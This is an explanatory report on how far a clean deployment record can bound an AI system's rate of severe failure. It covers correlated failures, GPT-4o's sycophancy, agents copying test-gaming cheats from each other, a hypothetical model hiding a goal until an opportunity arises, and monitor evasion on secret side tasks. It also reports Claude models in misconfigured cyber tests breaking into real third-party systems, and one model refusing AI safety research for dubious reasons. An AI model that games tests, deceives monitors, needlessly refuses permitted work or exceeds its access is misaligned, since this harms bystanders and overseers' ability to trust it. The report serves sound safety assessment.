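| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 2,700 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 2,700 years |

Much of the table favors the developer. Even if 99% of failures were common-cause, the other 1% would produce ten isolated failures in 1,000 days, giving somebody a chance to learn from them. A mass failure would come without warning only if the fault almost never appeared in one copy alone. Some faults, such as one that depends on the date, could behave this way, but a fault that many different requests can trigger probably would not.

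Of course, the assessor doesn't know the failure rate in advance. What a clean record provides is two separate bounds. If N copies run for D days without a severe failure, then at 95% confidence for each bound taken alone,

rate of separate failures < 3/(ND) per copy per day

rate of joint failures < 3/D events per day

The number of copies appears only in the first formula. With a million copies and 1,000 days, the bounds are 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻³, which differ by a factor of a million.

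For the model with 10 billion conversations in a year, the bound on separate failures is still 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per conversation, before allowing for clusters. For events that affect the whole service, the record covers one year, so the bound is three events a year. The Bayesian formula from the first section gives an even chance that a second year will pass without such an event, and that chance would be the same if the model had held only 10,000 conversations. If the trigger comes from outside, tripling the model's use next year would not make the event more likely, but it could triple the number of people affected. At 10 billion conversations a year, a day-long event could affect up to 27 million conversations.

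### How AI systems have failed together

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff saw the problem clearly, and they changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a change to one default personality could reach a very large number of people within about a day.

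The update's scores on OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

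A shared change raised the chance of a bad response across many kinds of conversation at once, though the result was not catastrophic and the copies did not all fail at the same moment. Staff caught the problem in days because the bad responses were common. A rare failure would have been much harder to catch. Suppose an update raised the rate of severe failure tenfold, from one in 10 billion conversations to one in a billion. At 27 million conversations a day, there would be roughly a 90% chance of seeing no severe failure in the first four days.

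Because all the copies shared one set of weights, OpenAI could also replace the faulty version everywhere in about a day. The final training requirements for pilots of the corrected 737 MAX came 20 months after the aircraft was grounded. An AI provider can therefore limit the damage from a shared fault much better than an aircraft manufacturer can, if the first failures are noticeable and not already catastrophic.

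Waymo's self-driving taxis failed together for a different reason. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

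In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours passed without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers as well as by dark signals. City officials said that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

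The cars' driving software seems to have worked roughly as intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars. The cars shared a queue for help from remote workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the workers can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 requests arrive each minute, waits are short. If 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits six minutes. Each car's chance of getting stuck then depends on how many other cars need help. Some stalled cars also blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which questioned an approach that treats each vehicle as independent.

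By then, Waymo had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience, and the confirmation procedure it had used since its early deployment had worked in smaller outages. For this kind of failure, the relevant exposure is the number of large power cuts the fleet had been through at close to its current size, not the number of miles it had driven. A bigger fleet accumulates miles faster, but it also puts more load on whatever its cars share, so past success with a small fleet may be weak evidence about a large one. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars that a whole region has lost power. Copies of an AI model can also share parts, such as a safety filter that checks every conversation or a team that reviews flagged ones.

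One copy can also pass a failure to another. Vaid studied this with the programming problems from the previous section, where one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. The agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore report the faulty test honestly or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

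Some of the joint failure came from wording that the agents shared. In teams that began with an empty record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid found that the extra cheating came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which counted any code as accepted if it passed the tests that agents could see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

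The rest came from seeing other agents cheat. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, and from 17% to 58% for another. Adding an AI reviewer didn't fully stop the spread. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway.

To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbors, with no labels showing whether it had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final figure was 12%. Contagion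 doesn't explain all of the cheating, because some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Contagion changes what a clean record is worth even if failures begin independently. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average, where R is below 1. One initial failure then leads to a total of

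1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures, which is ten if R is 0.9. A clean record limits how often an initial failure occurs, but the number of failures to expect is higher by this factor. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and one failure may keep spreading until it runs out of agents to reach.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it begins. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found the exploit by itself. The agents were proving mathematical statements and shared a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. One agent discovered how to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true, and others found its fraudulent proofs while searching the library for good techniques.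 Most of the 100 agents did not cheat.

It is also easy to overestimate how much bad behavior spreads between agents. In another incident, agents appeared to pick it up from a shared message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Whether different models fail separately

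If copies fail together because they share weights, one remedy is to use different models, much as Butler and Finelli's voting system used separately written programs. The evidence suggests that this helps less than one would expect from the number of models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair,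 from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They also simulated a job market in which each company interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each company instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is expected, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job and any sensible ranking would put them low.

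*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) presents a theory of when several classifiers trained on the same data will all get the same case wrong. Retraining with new random numbers can help if the cause is chance within the training process, but not if the data contain nothing about the case. For example, if a group makes up a fraction p of the population and the training sample has 1/p members, there is about a 37% chance that the sample includes nobody from the group, and all the classifiers may then fail on it together. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data. The theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, but something similar may apply to language models from different companies, since they also learn from much of the same public text.

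There is an important objection to the measurements. Imagine that half the questions are easy and two models always get them right, while the other half are hard and each model gets half of them wrong, independently of the other. Each model is wrong on 25% of questions. If errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 6.25%. They are actually both wrong on 12.5%, because both struggle with the same hard questions. In general, if θ(x) is the chance that either model gets question x wrong, then

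P(both wrong) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance term is zero only if all questions are equally hard. So two models can have a joint error rate well above a simple baseline even if neither influences the other and they share no special weakness.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. (Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues.) They reanalyzed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each possible answer a difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

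Their second experiment pointed to the opposite conclusion. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors no longer seemed related, even though the models probably have similar designs and training data. As they added models from other companies, the correlation reappeared. If every model in the sample makes the same mistake, a shared weakness looks statistically the same as a hard question. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent. They concluded that they couldn't tell which explanation was right for Helm.

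*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has the same problem. It compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. By the formula for effective sample size, three forecasters with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. But the paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome, 0 or 1, is the same for every model. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1 without the forecasters sharing any bias. So part of the 0.77 probably reflects how hard the events were to predict.

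For a safety claim, though, how often the models err together matters more than why. If a developer used one model to check the other in the example with easy and hard questions, the checker would be wrong in 50% of the cases where the first model was wrong, rather than the 25% expected if their errors were independent. The effect on the user is the same whether the models err together because they are alike or because the question is hard. Jo and colleagues' objection weakens the claim that AI companies are converging on the same model, but the developer still lacks the independence that a redundant system needs.

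Some pairs of models are less likely than others to make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to identify these pairs in advance. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, which form 703 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much more the two models' answers could be compressed together than separately, since texts with common patterns compress well together. They then corrected for how often each character appeared, so that the result mostly reflected the order of the text. They compared this result with how often the two models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

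Pairs whose answers had less in common by this measure failed together less often. The correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity in the meaning of their answers. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clear on only four individually. Difference in meaning did not by itself predict joint failure. On a measure of joint failure where 0 means chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance predicted. The chance baseline allows for especially tempting wrong answers, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model can still raise the joint-failure score.

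All of these studies concern ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to count. Severe failures may be more specific to one developer's training. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while most agents running some of OpenAI's models copied the cheat. For that failure, a mixed team would have been safer than a team of copies. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so the benefit of a particular combination may depend on the task.

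A developer who uses one company's model to check another's should therefore not multiply the two models' failure rates. If each model misses one dangerous request in 1,000, both would miss one in a million if their failures were independent. By the same calculation as for the two pumps, the rate at which both miss is about one in 10,000 with a β of 0.1, and one in 2,000 with a β of 0.5.

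## Separating high-stakes use from everyday use

Even if all the conversations in a record were independent, most might be irrelevant to the safety claim, because one mistake can cause severe harm only in some uses, such as controlling laboratory equipment or talking to someone in danger.

Engineers describe the mixture of uses with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and situations that a system encounters in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. Under this definition, a model's failure rate is always specific to a profile.

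### A separate bound for each kind of use

Suppose an assessor sorts conversations into kinds. Let wₖ be the share of conversations of kind k, and θₖ the chance that one of them fails severely. The overall failure rate is

p = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … = Σ wₖθₖ

A customer's operational profile is the share of its requests that falls into each category, so two customers of the same model can experience very different failure rates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on extracting official hazard statements from saved web pages about nine chemicals, with ten attempts per chemical. None of the models failed on chemicals with a single hazard statement. On chemicals with several, the best model never failed, but the weakest failed in 30 of 70 attempts. The weakest model would therefore fail about 34% of the time for a customer with 80% of its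 requests about chemicals with several statements, and about 9% of the time if that share were 20%. A record containing only chemicals with a single statement would show no difference between the three models.

The same reasoning applies to a record without failures. If nₖ independent conversations of kind k took place, the probability that none failed is

(1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

The highest θ₁ consistent with the record occurs when every other failure rate is zero. The other factors then equal 1, however many conversations they represent, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 3/n₁. The bound for each kind of use therefore depends only on exposure of that kind.

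In the running example, clustering reduced the 10 billion conversations to about 770 million effective ones. If one conversation in 100,000 is high-stakes, about 7,700 of these effective conversations are high-stakes, and the 95% upper bound on the high-stakes failure rate is 3/7,700, or about one in 2,600.

This bound is 100,000 times the overall one, but the worst case for next year is the same. The model has 100,000 high-stakes conversations a year, and at a rate of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ about 39 of them would fail. The overall bound gives the same worst case because it already allowed for every failure occurring in high-stakes use. The two bounds give different worst cases if the share of high-stakes use changes. If it grew to one conversation in 1,000 while total use stayed the same, the record would not rule out 3,900 severe failures a year.

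Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the general rule for nuclear protection systems. At 95% confidence, a record without failures limits the sum of all the nₖθₖ to about 3. The worst case puts all of that allowance into the kind of use that is most common in future relative to its past exposure. If the future shares are vₖ, the overall bound is therefore about

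3 × (the largest value of vₖ/nₖ)

In their example, 3,000 tests are spread over five kinds of emergency, with only six tests on the rarest kind. If emergencies at the plant occur in the same proportions as in the tests, the bound is 0.001. If the rarest kind rises from 0.2% of emergencies to 10.2%, at the expense of the most common kind, the bound rises to 0.040. Another 300 tests of the rarest kind would have kept the bound to 0.0022.

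In the running example, a developer could halve the high-stakes bound by running 7,700 realistic and independent tests of high-stakes conversations, while billions more everyday conversations would not change it. The tests count only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognize a test.

The figure of 7,700 also depends on high-stakes conversations being clustered like the rest, and they may be more concentrated. If 100 organizations had 1,000 such conversations each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each organization, the effective sample size would be about 200 and the bound would be 1.5%.

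An assessor could try to recover some of the lost evidence by assuming that the kinds are related, as Tunctürk and colleagues did. None of their models failed on the simpler chemicals, but the upper estimate of the failure rate there was 7.6% for the best model and 13.7% for the weakest, because the method took the weakest model's failures on harder chemicals into account. Similarly, an assessor who assumed that high-stakes conversations fail at most ten times as often as everyday ones could lower the bound from 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3.9 × 10⁻⁸.

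The entire improvement comes from the assumption, which is hard to defend for severe failures. Everyday conversations may have a low rate of severe failure because they offer no way to cause severe harm, and conversations like that don't count as operating exposure.

### Inputs missing from the record

If the record contains no examples of a kind of use, the bound for that kind is 1. Ladkin and Littlewood use such a case to explain why past and future inputs must have identical, not just similar, distributions.

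Some critical software has a maintenance mode that lets its developer inspect internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and while it is on, the software routinely fails to do its normal job. The developer gives a client an operating history that leaves out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to normal operation. The client's inputs match that history, except that they occasionally include the combination that switches the mode on. If this happens once in 1,000 uses, the software fails about once in 1,000 uses, even if the history contains a billion uses without a failure.

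The missing condition may be something that nobody intended the software to receive as an input. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a program whose developer had deliberately avoided dependence on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

The best-known case of this kind is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after launch on June 4, 1996. Its guidance depended on a unit that measured its position and movement. The unit's design, especially its software, was nearly the same as on Ariane 4. Furniss, reporting for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, counted 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with the unit.

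The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a function that aligned the unit before liftoff. On earlier Ariane rockets, the function kept running for a while after liftoff so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

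Ariane 5 followed a different path from Ariane 4 and built up horizontal speed faster. One value the function calculated depended on that speed and became too large for the software to convert into a smaller number format. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. When the conversion failed, the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup ran identical software and shut down at almost the same time.

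By the rule of three, 57 successful launches put the unit's failure rate at no more than about 5% per Ariane 4 launch. They provided no direct evidence about Ariane 5's flight path, on which failure was practically certain. The project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. The main system simulations used other software in place of the unit. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, and that there was "a definite risk" in treating use on Ariane 4 as validation.

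Engineers can sometimes transfer a reliability result to a new pattern of use. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, did so by calculating how much more often each segment of a program's code would run. A language model's weights don't divide into segments with separate functions like this, so an assessor would have to categorize the model's uses without relying on its internal structure, and the categories might miss differences that affect reliability.

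### How much use is high-stakes

*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results, then the damage before correction is at most about ρk. When ρk is small compared with everything at stake, retraining will fix bad behavior caused by a change in inputs before it does unacceptable damage.

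In low-stakes use, an assessor can relax Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for identical distributions. In high-stakes use, where a single failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, the first bad decision may come too soon for retraining to help. Christiano added that low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster if people don't understand what a system is doing, because the situation can deteriorate in many small steps. A count of severe failures per conversation would stay at zero during this gradual deterioration.

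Published figures give only a rough idea of how much real use is high-stakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. Anthropic's model Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible. That category includes sending an email to a customer, so much of it is probably not high-stakes. Some actions outside it could be high-stakes, such as retrieving the wrong patient's medical records.

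Claude also rated each call's risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. The highest average among its published examples was 6.0, for hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary software. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests, but it could not tell which actions had real effects. It looked at calls one at a time, so it could have missed harm caused by a series of steps that each looked harmless. To protect privacy, it left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, which may include some of the rarest and most consequential uses.

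Conversations with people in crisis are also high-stakes use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count. If 1,000 of 10 million messages are real cases, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 900 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. An assessor who counted every flag as high-stakes exposure would overstate that exposure by a factor of 11 and make the bound 11 times too low.

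The table applies these shares and two invented ones to the running example. OpenAI and Anthropic measured messages and tool calls rather than conversations, so the first three rows are only illustrative.

| Kind of use | Share | Conversations in the year | Effective conversations | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently irreversible actions | 0.8% | 80 million | 6.2 million | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
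| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 5 million | 380,000 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1 million | 77,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Running example | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 7,700 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A much rarer use | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 77 | 0.04 |

For conversations about suicide, an assessor can use targeted tests instead of relying on an upper bound calculated from zero observed failures. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 of these about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. A response that misses the standard isn't necessarily a severe failure, and OpenAI cautioned that error rates on such hard cases don't represent ordinary traffic. But these tests are better evidence of how the model handles a crisis than any number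 of conversations about other subjects.

### Why behavior may change when the stakes rise

The distinction between kinds of use matters more when models behave differently depending on the stakes. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compares how appropriately models behave in high-stakes and low-stakes versions of situations, across 144 combinations of model, field and value. The median difference was close to zero, but in 38 combinations the model scored more than 20 percentage points higher when the stakes were high. The largest gap was for honesty in medicine, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes.

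Those large gaps are reassuring, because the models behaved better at high stakes than a record of everyday use would have suggested. But they still show that behavior at one level of stakes can be a poor guide to behavior at another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models' attitudes to financial risk are also inconsistent across different sums. A customer might try out a model with $1,000 and then trust it with a retirement fund, which it might handle differently. Some change may be desirable, since people also tend to be more cautious with large sums, but any change makes the trial less informative.

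Unfamiliar inputs are one reason a model's behavior may change. Emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so a model may meet a combination of circumstances that appeared neither in its training nor in its operating record. Ariane 5 failed in this way. Everyday use provides some evidence about such cases if they resemble ones the model has handled, and a developer can design tests for those it foresees.

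High-stakes use may also give a model greater powers and access, so that the same behavior does more harm. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model that occasionally deleted files by accident in internal testing and, in rare instances, sent emails without authorization to complete a task. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 100,000 tasks. This is a nuisance if every file is backed up, but if the agent performs 10,000 tasks on a hospital's only copy of its records, there is about a 10% chance that it will destroy something irreplaceable. An assessor could estimate that risk from everyday use, but only if the record includes minor mistakes as well as severe failures.

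An accurate count of minor mistakes may not apply to high-stakes work if people supervise that work differently. In Anthropic's study of agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals but only 67% for complex ones. Giving a model more access can also let it take new actions, and its record contains no evidence about actions it could not have taken before.

### The model that waits

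A third possibility is that a model has a hidden goal and waits for a good opportunity to act on it, because acting at other times would usually lead to discovery. Its ordinary conversations would then look like those of a safe model.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) states the assumption that such a model would break. Inferring deployment behavior from test behavior requires the model to follow the same policy, or a sufficiently similar one, in both. But a model may follow different policies in what it takes to be different situations, even when the tasks look identical. The same objection applies to inferences from everyday to high-stakes use. Tunctürk and colleagues group tasks that are interchangeable in difficulty, but a waiting model would distinguish between conversations in the same group, perhaps using cues that the assessor had not noticed.

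By the earlier calculation for hidden goals, a large number of conversations is reassuring only if some of them offer an opportunity to act on those goals that the model would take. If one conversation in 100 billion offers such an opportunity, a clean record of 10 billion conversations multiplies the odds that the model is waiting for one by e⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.9. An assessor who started with a 1% probability that the model was waiting would lower it only to about 0.9%.

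Ten times as many conversations would reduce the suspicion to about 0.4% if they also included ten times as many opportunities to act. Additional conversations about recipes and homework would not change it. Opportunities might instead depend on how much access people give the model, and people tend to give it more as they come to trust it. A long clean record could then help create the first situation in which the model would act.

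Given this argument, reasons to doubt that an existing model is waiting have to come mostly from evidence other than the number of conversations. The argument doesn't show that any model is waiting, and a clean record cannot make that more likely.

### Anthropic's claim that behavior stays the same

Anthropic answered this concern in the *Sabotage Risk Report*, stating that its past models had not changed their behavior in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, broad internal use, ordinary public use and high-stakes use by customers. It based this on its monitoring and on informal reports from users. Even where it did not monitor use directly, it expected the people affected to report a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents.

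Anthropic then argued that if its training tended to produce models that behaved well only during tests, those models should have behaved differently somewhere after release, most likely when a model was especially confident that it was in real use and had a good opportunity to misbehave. It had seen no such change in Claude Opus 4.5, and it considered Opus 4.6 similar enough for this to be encouraging. The nearest thing to a counterexample came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic had missed this in its own tests, but the institute found it before the public release.

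The comparison is reasonable evidence about unfamiliar inputs and greater access, because ordinary weaknesses that matter in high-stakes use should sometimes show up in the comparison. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code that gave the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. Anthropic saw this both before and after release.

The strength of the comparison depends on how many high-stakes uses Anthropic could observe. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take 3,000 independent high-stakes uses without a failure, assuming that any failure would be noticed. Anthropic believed that governments accounted for a large majority of the sabotage risk not attributed to AI developers, but acknowledged that it had limited visibility into how governments used its models.

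The comparison is weaker still for a model that is waiting for an opportunity, because until it finds one it would behave the same way in testing and in use, as would a model with no hidden goal. Anthropic conceded that a model could in principle decide that it could not risk being caught, and then either not act at all or act only in ways that would "remain unnoticed over many months" after release. In that case, the absence of bad behavior in high-stakes use would not be sufficient evidence of safety.

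Anthropic nevertheless considered this very unlikely, mainly because it expected less skillful attempts to come first. A model that still gets dates wrong and accidentally deletes files would probably also make mistakes while hiding a goal. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task during other work while a monitor read its reasoning, the model succeeded 18% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of five successes in a row would be about 0.02%.

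This is good evidence that a model does not often attempt sabotage. It is less reassuring about a model that would try only once, at the easiest moment, or that has not tried yet. Anthropic addressed this problem more directly in another test, which measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it but a large deployment would include at least one case. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it probably had not drawn out the model's full ability at the task.

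Experiments with deliberately misaligned models provide some further support. Anthropic found that models it had trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted to lying when pressed, and that a model with a hidden objective needed intensive additional training before it stopped confessing. Most of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6. The evidence comes from studying how models behave when they have something to hide, so it would be about equally strong whether Opus 4.5 had held 10 million conversations or 10 billion.

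Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was a partial test of Anthropic's position. Anthropic reviewed its alignment for 24 hours before wider use by agents inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviors emerged only afterward, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to test thoroughly in that time.

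Testing does not always reveal what a model will do with more time and access. The most likely explanation is that a day was too short to reproduce those conditions, not that the model had been waiting. The episode also lends some support to Anthropic's expectation that early signs of trouble will be visible, since the behavior appeared while people were watching and before the model reached the public.

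## Checking that failures would have been noticed

The bound of one in 2,600 for high-stakes use assumes that no severe failure happened, but we know only that nobody recorded one. The absence of recorded failures means that none happened only if detection is perfect, which is one of Ladkin and Littlewood's three conditions.

### The corrected bound

Let the detection probability d be the chance that somebody would notice and record a severe failure if it happened. A conversation adds a failure to the record only if the model fails, with probability p, and somebody notices, with probability d. So a conversation leaves the record clean with probability 1 − pd, and n independent conversations all do so with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pd ≈ 3/n, and therefore

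p ≈ 3/(nd)

When d is 1, this is the ordinary rule of three. Missing half of all failures (d = 0.5) has the same effect as halving the exposure. When d is 0, even a long record provides no evidence.

In practice d is often the product of coverage (the share of use that anyone examines) and sensitivity (the chance that an examination catches a severe failure that is there). Suppose the developer in the running example examines a tenth of all conversations with a method that catches half of severe failures. Then d = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The 7,700 effective high-stakes conversations count as only 385, and the bound rises to 3/385, or 7.8 × 10⁻³, which is about one in 128. With 100,000 high-stakes conversations a year, the record would be consistent with 780 severe failures in a year in which none was noticed.

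The figure of 385 is based on the assumption that the developer notices either all or none of the failures in each batch of related failures. That is reasonable if the developer can see only a tenth of its customers, since the failures from any one application are then either all visible or all hidden. If each of the 13 failures in a typical batch instead had an independent 5% chance of detection, the developer would notice at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%, and the bound would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴. The real situation is probably between these two cases, because a method that misses one failure will often miss similar ones for the same reason. Still, a developer with a fixed budget for checking learns more by sampling a few conversations from every customer than by reading everything from a few customers.

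An average value of d can be misleading. If a method catches 90% of crude failures and 1% of subtle ones, the same clean record gives a bound for subtle failures 90 times as high as the bound for crude ones. An assessor who estimates d from failures already found will tend to overestimate it, because those failures were easier to find.

A better way to estimate sensitivity is to plant known failures and count how many the method catches. If you plant 20 and it catches them all, its sensitivity is above 86% with 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works only to the extent that the planted failures resemble real ones.

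### Three incidents, then a fourth

In 2026 Anthropic found severe failures that had gone unnoticed for months in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target machine and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is normal in such tests.

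| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | mistook a real company for the fictional target; in the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted a record |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
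| Internal research model | 1 | broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test the scan covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

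In March, METR drew some reassurance from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. But an early version of the model had already attacked a third party during a test in January, and this went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found the incident in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set of transcripts that its scan had missed. The tests in that set had also had internet access.

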